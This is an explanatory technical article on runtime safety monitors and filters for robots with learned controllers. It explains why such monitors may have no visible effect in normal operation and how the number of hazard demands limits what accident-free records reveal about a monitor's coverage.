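# Runtime safety monitors for learned robot controllers: why a safety layer may have no effect during normal operation

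## How a runtime safety monitor works with a learned controller

A runtime safety monitor checks a robot's actions while the robot runs, and replaces, alters or stops any action that would lead to harm. Engineers fit these monitors to cars, drones, robot arms, walking machines and aircraft. Other names for them include safety filter, safety layer, shield and run time assurance. They have attracted particular interest for robots with a learned controller, where a trained policy, rather than a hand-written control law, proposes the actions.

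A monitor of this kind intervenes only when a hazard is near. In normal ("nominal") operation, with no fault or unusual hazard, a good controller keeps the robot away from hazards and the monitor passes every action through unchanged. A working monitor then looks the same as a broken one, so telling them apart requires other evidence. Judging that evidence requires some knowledge of what a monitor does at each check.

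### Why engineers do not rely on the learned controller alone

A learned controller may be trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), by imitating human demonstrations, or as a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. In each case, the network's weights determine the behaviour, so an inspector has no written rules to read. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, their survey of the field, that a skill learned under one set of conditions can also fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes. For example, a robot may recognise a new cup but have no workable way to grip it.

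Testing can often reveal failures but cannot show their absence, as *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) observes. It also cannot confirm very low failure rates, such as civil aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure of about one in a billion flight hours, because no test programme flies that long. Mathematical proof is the obvious alternative, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports severe problems of scale and specification when engineers apply it directly to large neural models. Specification is hard partly because nobody can formally define the right response to every camera image. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) adds that neural networks usually run on general-purpose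 operating systems, where their response times vary widely and intruders have more ways to attack.

Engineers usually place a simpler component, the monitor, between the learned controller and the motors, and check that component thoroughly. According to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on such designs, verifying the monitor does not become harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work when they change the controller. This is especially useful for learned controllers, which developers retrain often. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that these benefits are lost under a widely used certification pattern. Hobbs and colleagues advise against a monitor where a simple controller would do the job, since the monitor adds cost, complexity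 and more parts that can fail. They also do not regard it as a substitute for some confidence in the controller.

### The Simplex switch

The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, grew out of work on radar and feedback control in 1992 and 1993 and did not originally involve machine learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe the problem it addressed. Factories and armed forces kept outdated software because a mistake in an upgrade could bring down the whole plant. Running copies on several computers and taking a majority vote did not help, because the old software would outvote even a good upgrade installed on a minority of the computers, while a bug installed on the majority would bring the system down. Simplex kept a trusted controller ready beside the new one and let the new one run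 only while the plant stayed within stated limits. In the demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, and audience members could insert any bug they liked into the running control software. The bugs could not make the control worse than the trusted controller's. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, applied the design to chemical vapour deposition, an industrial process for laying down thin films.

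Lui Sha later turned the design into a general principle, "using simplicity to control complexity", in a 2001 paper of that name. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose a programmer has proved a slow sorting program correct and has a fast one that nobody can verify. The programmer can still use the fast program if a verified wrapper stops it from altering the items, checks that its output is in order, and runs the slow program if the answer is wrong or late. Robot commands are harder to check because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha therefore proposes a weaker test, which rejects a command only if it might take the system beyond the point where the simple controller could recover it. Sha finds the same idea in the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should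 keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle.

With a learned controller in the untrusted role, one check runs as follows:

1. The monitor reads the robot's state and the action that the learned controller proposes.
2. It predicts the state to which that action would bring the robot by the next check.
3. It tests whether the backup action (braking to a stop, for instance), begun from that predicted state, would still avoid harm.
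4. If so, the proposed action goes to the motors. If not, the backup action replaces it.

The third step has to check more than whether the robot is safe at the moment, because a robot that has broken no safety limit may already be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. They call the states that break no limit the *constraint set*, and reserve the term *safe set* for the subset from which the system will keep meeting the limits under a given controller. The monitor therefore has to identify the safe set for the backup action, which contains the states from which that action still works. Engineers can compute this set in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup action at every check. Designs also differ in when they hand control back. Some do so as soon as the danger has passed, which can make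 the robot switch repeatedly between the two controllers, while others keep the backup active until a separate condition is met.

Nesti and colleagues built a version with a region computed in advance, for a pendulum that a small neural network keeps upright. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor combines the two angles and their rates of change into a single number, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup controller is certain to recover. The backup takes over at 1, and the network regains control once the number falls below 0.1. The size of the region affects performance as well as safety. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that the learned controller has only as much freedom as the certified region allows, so an overcautious calculation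 takes away freedom that the robot could have used safely. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) reports 24 trials of this design with a 6,000 kg robot on asphalt and soft ground, with supervision every 50 milliseconds.

### A robot that brakes before a wall

For example, a robot drives straight at a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance from speed *v* with deceleration *a* is *v*²/(2*a*), or 0.25 m here. The monitor checks the robot every 0.1 s, so the robot travels 0.10 m between checks. The backup action is full braking.

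At each check the monitor allows another step only if one more step at full speed, followed by braking, would still stop the robot short of the wall. With *d* for the distance to the wall, the condition is

*d* − 0.10 m ≥ 0.25 m, or *d* ≥ 0.35 m.

Suppose the robot is 0.42 m from the wall at one check. The monitor allows the next step, which brings the robot to 0.32 m. At the next check the monitor brakes, and the robot stops 7 cm from the wall. The worst case is a check at exactly 0.35 m. The monitor still allows the step, so the robot starts braking at 0.25 m and stops right at the wall, which the example counts as just acceptable.

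The monitor needs the extra 0.10 m because the robot travels that far between checks. If the monitor compared the distance with 0.25 m alone, it would let the robot continue at 0.26 m and not brake until the next check, a tenth of a second later, at 0.16 m. The robot would then hit the wall at 0.6 m/s. Nesti and colleagues left the corresponding look-ahead out of their pendulum monitor, although they acknowledge that a guarantee requires it. Their reasons were that computing time was short, their region was a cautious underestimate, and the problem never arose in their experiments. The last reason is weak if the experiments rarely took the pendulum to the edge of the region.

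A learned controller that always turns the robot back at 0.8 m begins the turn 0.45 m before the monitor's threshold. The robot needs only 0.25 m to stop, so no check ever fails. The monitor evaluates its inequality ten times a second and passes the action on each time.

### The filter that makes the smallest correction

A Simplex monitor gives the learned controller either full command or none. The second common design changes the proposed action as little as safety permits. At each check, it solves a small optimisation problem to find, among the actions that meet a safety condition, the one closest to the proposed action. If the proposed action already meets the condition, it is itself the closest, so the monitor leaves it unchanged.

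The safety condition usually comes from a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the robot's state that is non-negative on the set of states to be kept safe and zero at that set's edge. The filter requires that

rate of change of *h* + α(*h*) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge *h* is large, and the robot may approach quickly. Close to it the permitted rate of approach shrinks, and at the edge itself it is zero.

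Suppose the controller sets the robot's speed directly. Let *h* be the distance *d* to the wall, and let α(*h*) be 2*h*. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ 2*d*. The filter leaves a proposed speed of 1 m/s unchanged until the robot is 0.5 m from the wall, then reduces it to 0.8 m/s at 0.4 m and 0.2 m/s at 0.1 m. The factor 2 suits these brakes because a robot that follows the limit decelerates at twice its speed, which is never more than 2 m/s². If the robot approaches at an angle, the filter reduces only the part of its velocity that points at the wall.

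The gentler response has to begin earlier, at 0.5 m instead of 0.35 m. Hobbs and colleagues found a similar difference when they simulated a vehicle under constant acceleration towards an obstacle. The filters were slightly more conservative than the switches, though all of them confined the vehicle to much the same region. They also describe a filter of this type in use at the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users upload their own code to drive a swarm of small robots. The staff do not try to verify the code. The filter prevents collisions between the robots and otherwise does not interfere with the experiments.

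### The alarm that triggers a protective stop

The simplest design stops the robot when an alarm condition is met, and a person then has to restart it. This design needs neither a region of recoverable states nor an optimisation.

Nesti and colleagues put a safety monitor on a wheeled rover that a neural network steers along a corridor. Every 100 milliseconds, a laser scanner returns a cloud of points. The monitor discards points higher than the rover and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side. It then compares these distances with three nested zones. An obstacle in the outermost zone caps the speed at 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone caps it at 1 m/s. One in the innermost zone triggers a stop, which a human operator must acknowledge before the network can drive again. The network also has a camera, but the monitor uses only the laser, whose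 distance readings are more dependable.

In an ordinary run this monitor had no effect. The network's output cannot exceed 1 m/s, so the two speed caps never took effect, and the rover reached the end of the course without a stop. The experimenters had to create a hazard or a fault to see the monitor act. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. When they doubled the network's output to imitate a cyber-attack, the caps limited the rover's speed through the bends. They had also kept the zones at the sides small, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor about two metres wide.

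### Demands, interventions and coverage

A *demand* is a situation in which harm would occur unless the monitor acted. An *intervention* is any moment when the monitor makes the executed action differ from the proposed one. An intervention without a demand, such as a needless stop, is a *false intervention*. *Coverage* is the share of demands in which the monitor prevents the harm, so a monitor that prevents harm in 19 of 20 demands has a coverage of 95%.

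A cautious monitor can intervene without a demand. Suppose that an engineer raises the braking robot's threshold from 0.35 m to 1 m for extra safety. The monitor now stops the robot on every approach, although the controller would have turned back at 0.8 m and avoided a collision each time. Unnecessary interventions can also occur at the correct threshold. A controller that updates its commands every hundredth of a second and always brakes at 0.30 m would stop a few centimetres short of the wall unaided. But if the monitor checks at 0.34 m, it brakes first, because its rule allows for a full step at full speed that this controller would not have taken.

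False interventions waste time and can also lead operators to switch a monitor off. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which monitors a human pilot on the F-16 fighter and rolls the aircraft level and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. One pilot in a study of the system indicated that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The developers therefore designed the system to stay inactive in normal operation, and ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They did not count a pull-up as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a pull-up could still clear the ground.

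A faulty monitor can also miss a demand. Suppose someone has entered the robot's braking deceleration as 4 m/s² when it is actually 2 m/s². The monitor then computes a stopping distance of 0.125 m and allows another step at any distance down to 0.225 m. One day the learned controller fails and keeps driving towards the wall. The check at 0.30 m passes. The next check, at 0.20 m, fails and the monitor brakes, but the robot needs 0.25 m to stop and hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s. The demand counts against the monitor's coverage even though the monitor intervened, because the harm still occurred. On every earlier day, when the controller turned back at 0.8 m, the robot moved exactly as it would have with the correct figure or with no monitor.

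## When the monitor leaves the controller's actions unchanged

In the wall example, the monitor passes every action because its inequality holds at every check. Whether this happens on a given run depends on the monitor's rule, on the controller and on where the robot goes. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, make the condition precise with the *filter-inactive set*, or *inactive set* for short. It contains the states that break no safety limit and in which the monitor's output equals the controller's proposal. If π(*x*) is the action that the controller proposes in state *x*, and F(*x*) is the action that the monitor sends to the motors, the inactive set is

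{ *x* in the constraint set : F(*x*) = π(*x*) }.

The inactive set depends on both the monitor and the controller. The example robot drives at 1 m/s, so its monitor is inactive at distances of 0.35 m or more. If developers retrain the controller to drive at 0.5 m/s and the monitor uses the robot's actual speed, the robot covers 0.05 m between checks and stops in about 0.06 m. The same monitor is then inactive down to about 0.11 m. The inactive set also differs from the safe set. At 0.30 m and 1 m/s, the robot can still stop, so the state is safe, but the monitor already brakes.

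### Three monitors that use a backup action

Kim, Menon and colleagues compare three designs that rely on a backup action. In each, the backup action must bring the robot to a set of resting states where it can stay safely for good, such as parked positions in a side bay. It must do this within a fixed time and without breaking a limit.

Two of the designs test a trial trajectory, in which the robot follows the learned controller for a time *T* and the backup action from then on. The trial is valid if it breaks no limit and ends in a resting state. The conditions for inactivity are:

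- *Model Predictive Shielding* tries one value of *T*, the time until the next check. It is inactive exactly when that trial is valid.
- *gatekeeper* tries many values of *T*, up to a chosen horizon. It is inactive exactly when at least one trial with a positive *T* is valid.
- *Backup CBF* (for control barrier function) makes the smallest sufficient correction instead of switching. It predicts where the backup action would take the robot from its current state, and imposes a barrier condition at each point of that path. It is inactive exactly when the proposed action already meets all of these conditions.

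Model Predictive Shielding uses the same rule as the wall monitor. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022) give a matching condition for a Simplex filter in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*.

Kim, Menon and colleagues then prove that wherever Model Predictive Shielding is inactive, gatekeeper is inactive too, as long as gatekeeper's horizon is at least one check interval. The single trial that Model Predictive Shielding runs is among those gatekeeper can run, so if it is valid, gatekeeper has a valid trial. The reverse fails when the backup action works only after the controller has made some further progress.

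Backup CBF never tests a trial trajectory, so comparing it with gatekeeper takes more steps. Suppose Backup CBF is inactive at a state *x* in the safe set and at every nearby state in the safe set. Backup CBF keeps the robot in the safe set, and the robot moves continuously, so the robot stays among those states for a short time. During that time the filter changes nothing, so the controller alone would also keep the robot in the safe set, and the backup action would still work at the end of that time. This trajectory is a valid trial for gatekeeper, so gatekeeper is also inactive at *x*.

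This argument covers only the interior of Backup CBF's inactive set. At the edge, the robot may leave the set immediately, so the short time used in the proof may not exist. Even in the interior, that time may be too short to matter in practice, because a real gatekeeper tests values of *T* on a grid whose spacing may be longer.

### Needless interventions caused by the backup action

The inclusions reflect a weakness that Kim, Menon and colleagues call "safety evaluation on backup". The monitor checks whether the backup action would work, although the controller may not need it. If the backup action is poorly suited to the situation, the monitor intervenes even if the controller's own course is safe.

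One simulation shows this on a highway where the lane ahead is clear, another vehicle occupies the adjacent lane, and the backup action is to change to an empty lane further over. Model Predictive Shielding and Backup CBF began the lane change although nothing was in the way. They left the controller in charge for 67.5% and 60.8% of the time, while gatekeeper did so for 100%. In the other simulation, an obstacle as wide as a hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and the backup action is to hide in a side pocket. The first two monitors sent the robot back to the pocket each time the obstacle approached, and it never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once, left when a later retreat had become possible, and reached its goal. The controller stayed in charge for 55.3% of the steps with Model Predictive Shielding, 28.8% with Backup CBF and 87.5%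 with gatekeeper. Each figure averages only five trials of one scene, so the ranking matters more than the exact percentages.

The drawback of gatekeeper is that it has to simulate the controller for longer, up to 6 seconds on the highway and 10 seconds in the hallway. That is feasible for a controller that acts on positions and speeds, like the hand-designed ones in these two simulations. It would be much harder for one that acts on camera images, because the monitor would have to predict the images too.

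In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) propose another remedy, a monitor that simulates a library of manoeuvres, including the controller's own course. The monitor selects one manoeuvre that would break no limit, derives a barrier condition from it, and makes the smallest correction to the controller's proposed action needed to meet that condition. If the action already meets it, the correction is zero.

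Their results also show that making the smallest correction at each check is not always best. In 100 simulated hospital scenes, a robot shared narrow corridors with 50 moving people and with stretchers that travelled faster than it could. It had to enter a side room to let the stretchers pass. The robot succeeded in 86 scenes when the monitor selected the manoeuvre that left the widest choice of permitted actions, but in only one when the monitor selected the manoeuvre that required the least correction at that moment. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues observe that the second rule tends to favour more restrictive conditions, which can leave the robot without a permitted action later.

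### The barrier filter's correction

A plain control-barrier filter needs no backup action, and its condition for inactivity follows from a short calculation. An action *u* changes the barrier function *h* at the rate *L* + *G*·*u*. Here *L* is the part of the rate that does not depend on the action, and *G* is a vector that gives the effect of each component of the action. Let *u*₀ be the proposed action, and define its margin as

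*a* = *L* + *G*·*u*₀ + α(*h*).

The proposal *u*₀ meets the barrier condition exactly when *a* ≥ 0. The filter looks for the shortest correction *w* such that *u*₀ + *w* meets the condition, which means *a* + *G*·*w* ≥ 0.

If *a* ≥ 0, then *w* = 0 is enough, and no correction is shorter. If *a* < 0, the correction must make *G*·*w* at least −*a*. Since *G*·*w* can never exceed |*G*| |*w*|, the length of *w* must be at least −*a*/|*G*|. A correction of exactly that length works only if it points along *G*. Both cases fit one formula:

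*w* = max(0, −*a*/|*G*|²) *G*.

Cohen, Ong and colleagues give the correction in this form in *Characterizing Smooth Safety Filters via the Implicit Function Theorem* (2023). It is zero exactly when the proposed action already meets the barrier condition. If *G* is zero, no action can affect the rate at that moment, but the definition of a control barrier function guarantees that *a* is positive, so no correction is needed. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues derive the same result with a Lagrange multiplier in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026). They add that the filter alters the controller's dynamics while it is active and preserves them exactly otherwise.

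*No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) specifies that the formula applies to a single obstacle and to actions without limits. With several obstacles, the filter leaves the proposed action unchanged only if it meets the condition for every obstacle. When the motors have limits, the proposal must also stay within them. The algorithm in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) first cuts the proposal back to what the motors can deliver and then tests the barrier condition, so it changes a proposal beyond the motors' range even when no hazard is nearby.

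### How a tuning constant decides what "near" means

The function α extends the filter's condition into the interior of the safe set and determines how far from a hazard the filter becomes active. In principle, the filter needs to restrict the robot only at the edge of the set, but Ravaioli and colleagues explain that this is impractical because the edge has no volume.

Suppose a robot must stay at least *d*_min = 0.2 m from a wall, and its controller approaches at *v* = 0.5 m/s. With *h* = *d* − *d*_min and α as a simple multiplier, the barrier condition is

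*v* ≤ α(*d* − *d*_min), or *d* ≥ *d*_min + *v*/α.

For α = 1 per second, the filter is inactive beyond 0.2 + 0.5/1 = 0.7 m. For α = 5 per second, it is inactive beyond 0.2 + 0.5/5 = 0.3 m. If the controller always turns back at 0.5 m, the filter intervenes on every approach when α = 1 and never when α = 5. The robot, wall and controller are the same in both cases, so the number of interventions partly reflects the filter's tuning.

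Engineers cannot raise α freely to keep the filter inactive, because the filter's condition assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. At α = 10 per second, the filter does not act until the distance falls to 0.25 m. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.0625 m to stop from 0.5 m/s, so even if it brakes fully from 0.25 m, it comes to rest at 0.1875 m, inside the forbidden 0.2 m.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, measured this effect in simulation, with ten obstacles and 100 random trials per setting. A robot that could set its velocity directly had no collisions at gains from 1 to 5. A robot with inertia and a top speed of 3 m/s had no collisions at gains of 1 and 2, but collided in 33% of trials at a gain of 3, 68% at 4 and 82% at 5. Kim adds that the absence of collisions does not prove a setting valid. *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical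 Control* (2025) reports safety violations on a real robot at gains of 10, 20 and 30.

A designer can first find a range of gains for which the filter always has a permitted action, then choose a gain from it. *SC3BF* (2026) does this for moving obstacles, and notes that a larger gain within the range still lets the robot approach them faster. Filters that use a learned measure of danger have a comparable setting. In *AnySafe* (2025), a calibrated threshold sets how early the filter activates, and a stricter calibration keeps the robot further from failure.

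### Why the monitored and unmonitored runs are identical

A monitor has no effect on a robot's motion if the unmonitored robot would never leave the inactive set. In that case, two runs from the same starting state and under the same disturbances, one with the monitor and one without, are identical.

For a monitor that checks at regular intervals, the proof goes step by step:

1. Both runs start in the same state, so the controller proposes the same action in both.
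2. That state lies in the inactive set, so the monitor passes the action unchanged, and both robots execute it.
3. The same state, action and disturbance lead to the same next state. It also lies in the inactive set, because the unmonitored run never leaves it. The argument now repeats from step 1.

If the controller picks its actions partly at random, the runs with and without the monitor must use the same random draws. With different draws, the runs differ, but the monitor still doesn't change the probabilities of the controller's actions.

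For a monitor that acts continuously, the proof uses the robot's equation of motion. Along the unmonitored path, the monitor's output equals the controller's proposal at every moment, so this path also satisfies the equation for the monitored robot. If that equation has only one solution from the starting state, the monitored robot must follow the same path. Kim, Menon and colleagues use the same kind of uniqueness argument when comparing gatekeeper with Backup CBF. Uniqueness normally requires that the monitor's output does not change too abruptly with the state (that it is locally Lipschitz). Well inside the inactive set, the monitor's output is the controller's output, so it is enough for the controller to meet this condition. At the edge of the set, whether the condition holds also depends on how the monitor changes the controller's output.

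If the monitor never intervenes during a run, the robot would have behaved the same way without it. Engineers can therefore tell from the log that the monitor had no effect on that run, without a second run.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove a "transparency" theorem that gives conditions under which the monitor never overrides the learned controller. In their design, an unverified backup controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the learned controller's action, and a decision module checks the sequence. The learned controller keeps control at every step if each of its actions leaves some safe continuation, the backup controller finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe sequence. Safety does not depend on these three conditions. The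 system stays safe if it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one, even if the module rejects every proposed sequence and so intervenes constantly.

Neither proof uses the monitor's behaviour outside the inactive set. Two monitors that act identically along the robot's path produce the same motion, even if they differ elsewhere. A monitor with a disconnected output passes every action, so its inactive set is the whole constraint set. In the wall example, the monitor with the wrong braking figure is inactive down to 0.225 m, and the correct one is inactive down to 0.35 m. A controller that turns back at 0.8 m stays inside all three inactive sets.

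### Cases where the claim fails

The proof assumes that an inactive monitor passes on the proposed action unchanged and without delay, and that whether the monitor intervenes depends only on the current state. Real monitors can violate each of these assumptions.

A monitor can delay the robot's actions even when it changes none of them, because the motors may have to wait for its output. At 1 m/s, a delay of 0.05 s moves the controller's turn from 0.8 m to 0.75 m from the wall. In the highway simulation, Backup CBF took 27.9 milliseconds on average, more than half of the 50 milliseconds between checks. In the design of Mehmood and colleagues, a check that exceeds its time limit triggers a stored safe sequence, so a slow computer can cause an intervention when no hazard is present. An experimenter can separate the effect of running a monitor from the effect of its interventions by adding a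 condition in which the monitor runs but does not act. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) uses a reference condition of this kind in one of its benchmarks, running its filter's lookahead without letting it act.

**Soft blending.** Some monitors mix the controller's action with a safe one instead of choosing between them. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, do this so that the controller can keep learning without abrupt interruptions. The weight on the safe action is

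(e^(*p*(1 − *m*)) − 1) / (e^*p* − 1),

where *m* is the safety margin, from 0 at the boundary to 1 at its greatest, and *p* controls how sharply the weight rises. The weight is zero only at *m* = 1. With *p* = 5, for example, it is about 1% at a margin of 0.8 and 36% at a margin of 0.2. The inactive set shrinks to the states with full margin and any others where the two actions happen to agree.

Smoothing a barrier filter can have the same effect. The correction formula has a kink at *a* = 0, which causes trouble in layered designs that need its derivative. A known smooth alternative, based on Sontag's formula, replaces max(0, −*a*/*b*) with

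(−*a* + √(*a*² + σ*b*²)) / *b*, where *b* = |*G*|² and σ is a small positive constant.

This expression is positive for every *a*, so the filter changes the action at least slightly whenever *G* is not zero. Cohen and colleagues found that the filter remained too invasive however small they made σ. The formula explains this result, because as σ shrinks, the correction to a safe action vanishes but the correction to an unsafe one approaches twice the necessary size.

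Some monitors have memory, so the current state alone does not determine whether they will intervene. The pendulum monitor of Nesti and colleagues takes over when its danger value reaches 1 and hands back control only below 0.1. At a value of 0.5, it is inactive if no alarm has occurred and active if the pendulum is still recovering from one. Gatekeeper also has memory, since it can store a valid time *T* and count it down between searches. The filter in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) enforces rules about the order and timing of events, so whether it intervenes can depend on everything the robot has done so far. The claim holds again if the monitor's memory counts as part of the state, but both runs must then start with the same memory, because an alarm left over from an earlier run can make them differ.

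Many barrier filters use a general-purpose optimiser that stops once its answer is close enough, so the output may differ from the controller's proposed action in the sixth decimal place even when the exact correction is zero. The robot's motion would hardly change, but a log that counts every numerical difference would record an intervention at every check. The algorithm of Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha avoids this by testing the proposed action first and returning it unchanged if it passes. Rounding can still reverse the test's result near the limit, so they add a separate verification step, which can also report a case as unresolved. Kim notes that solver tolerances can also make a filter's output jump, which undermines the uniqueness that the continuous proof requires.

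Random sampling is a coarser approximation. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that draws a number of possible continuations and passes the proposed action if at least one is safe. If each draw has a 1% chance of being safe, 300 independent draws would all be unsafe about 5% of the time, and the filter would override the controller needlessly. The same action in the same state can therefore pass at one check and fail at the next. Park and colleagues limit needless overrides with a statistical bound. When the filter intervenes, the chance of drawing a safe continuation should be below a chosen level.

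### Three senses of "no effect"

People who report that a monitor had no effect may mean that it changed no action, that it changed no outcome, or that the run gave no information about it. Some of these can be true while others are false.

The identical-trajectory argument implies that a monitor that changes no action also changes no outcome, except through delay. But a monitor can change actions without changing a particular outcome. On the simulated highway, the vehicle reached its goal with all three monitors, although Model Predictive Shielding overrode the controller for 32.5% of the time and Backup CBF for 39.2%. Those interventions had no effect on arrival but a large effect on lane changes, so a claim about outcomes has to specify which outcome it means.

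People can learn about a monitor from a run only if a working monitor and a faulty one would probably have left different records. Interventions do not guarantee such a difference. The filter with α = 1 per second slows the robot on every approach, which shows that its commands reach the motors but not whether it could stop a robot whose controller had failed at full speed.

A run without interventions can still help people find a fault in the monitor if the monitor logs the stopping distance it computes at each check. Suppose someone has entered the wrong braking deceleration, so the monitor computes 0.125 m when the robot's actual stopping distance is 0.25 m. A video of the robot turning back at 0.8 m would not show this error, but an engineer who had measured the actual distance could find it in the log before the monitor had ever intervened.

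## What uneventful operation shows about the monitor

Thousands of episodes without an accident give developers good reason to trust a robot as a whole, but how much they should trust its monitor depends on how often those episodes required the monitor to intervene.

### Accident rate, demand rate and coverage

If a monitor causes no accidents itself, an accident happens only when a demand arises and the monitor fails to prevent the harm. Therefore

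accident rate = demand rate × (1 − coverage).

The factor 1 − coverage is the *miss rate*. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured these quantities for a simulated car with a neural-network controller and a laser-based monitor that triggers emergency braking. In the lightest traffic, an early version of the controller crashed 0.95 times per kilometre without the monitor. That rate is far too high for road use, but it gave the researchers many crashes to count. The monitor prevented 76% of those crashes, leaving 0.95 × 0.24 = 0.228 per kilometre.

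The simulation left out accidents that the monitor might cause, such as a rear-end collision after a needless emergency stop. If a monitor can cause such accidents, the equation needs another term to account for them.

A low accident rate can come from rare demands or from high monitor coverage. Suppose robot A meets a demand once in 100 episodes and has a monitor with 99.9% coverage, while robot B meets a demand once in 100,000 episodes and its monitor is disconnected. Both average one accident per 100,000 episodes, and each has about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 episodes without one. If both move to a crowded building where one episode in ten contains a demand, and coverage stays the same, A will average one accident per 10,000 episodes and B one per ten.

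### Why only demands carry information about coverage

Suppose each episode contains a demand with probability *d*, and the monitor handles a demand with probability *c*, its coverage. An episode then has no demand with probability 1 − *d*, a handled demand with probability *dc*, and a missed demand with probability *d*(1 − *c*). If *N* episodes contain *k* demands, of which the monitor misses *m*, the probability of that record is proportional to

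(1 − *d*)^(*N* − *k*) *d*^*k* × *c*^(*k* − *m*) (1 − *c*)^*m*.

Statisticians call this expression the likelihood. Coverage appears only in the last two factors, which depend on the number of demands and misses but not on the number of episodes. If there were no demands, *k* and *m* are zero and both factors equal 1 for every value of *c*. The record is then equally probable with a perfect monitor or a disconnected one, so it doesn't change the estimate of coverage.

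In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) start by assuming that all failure probabilities are equally likely. On that assumption, a monitor that has handled all *n* demands so far will handle the next one with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This probability is 1/2 before any test, and it is still 1/2 after 10,000 episodes without a demand. After ten handled demands it is 11/12, or about 92%.

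The argument assumes that the observer's beliefs about *d* and *c* are independent. Someone who believes that teams that build good controllers also build good monitors may gain confidence in the monitor from quiet runs. Someone who expects a careful controller to leave only the hardest demands, a possibility that Terrosi and colleagues raise for controllers that keep training, may lose confidence after the same runs. Both changes come from the assumed link between *d* and *c*, not from observing the monitor.

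An observer can also learn about coverage without recognising individual demands, if the demand rate is known from another source. At one demand per 1,000 episodes, a robot with a disconnected monitor would have about ten accidents in 10,000 episodes. Its chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000, so an accident-free record would be strong evidence that the monitor prevents at least some accidents. If the demand rate is unknown, the same record could mean that demands are rare.

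### How many demands are enough

If each trial fails with probability *F*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *F*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *F* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

*F* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

Gao and colleagues apply this formula to robot trials and find an upper bound on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. *CORE-RL* (2026) instead starts with a target failure rate and calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show, at the lower confidence level of 90%, that a reinforcement-learning policy fails in fewer than 5% of episodes.

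If each episode counts as one trial, 10,000 episodes without an accident put the accident rate below about 3 per 10,000 episodes. This bound holds under the conditions of those episodes whether or not the monitor works, because the calculation does not involve it.

To put a bound on the miss rate, the trials have to be demands. At one demand per 1,000 episodes, the same 10,000 episodes contain about ten. If the monitor handles all ten, its miss rate is below 26% with 95% confidence. A monitor that misses one demand in four would still handle ten in a row about 6% of the time. Tighter bounds need many more demands:

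| Demands handled, none missed | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) | Episodes needed at one demand per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no bound | no number is enough |
| 10 | 26% | 10,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 59,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 299,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2,995,000 |

If an episode lasts one minute, 299,000 episodes take about 208 days of continuous running. A better controller produces fewer demands, so the wait is longer. At one demand per 100,000 episodes, 299 demands would take about 57 years.

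These figures also assume that demands are independent. Gao and colleagues note that shared equipment, the same operators or continuous operation can make robot trials depend on one another. For example, ten demands that all involve the same trolley in the same doorway provide less evidence about coverage than ten varied ones. Gao and colleagues add that claims about rare events need exposure counts. For a monitor, exposure means the number of demands.

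### Reliability tests for protection systems

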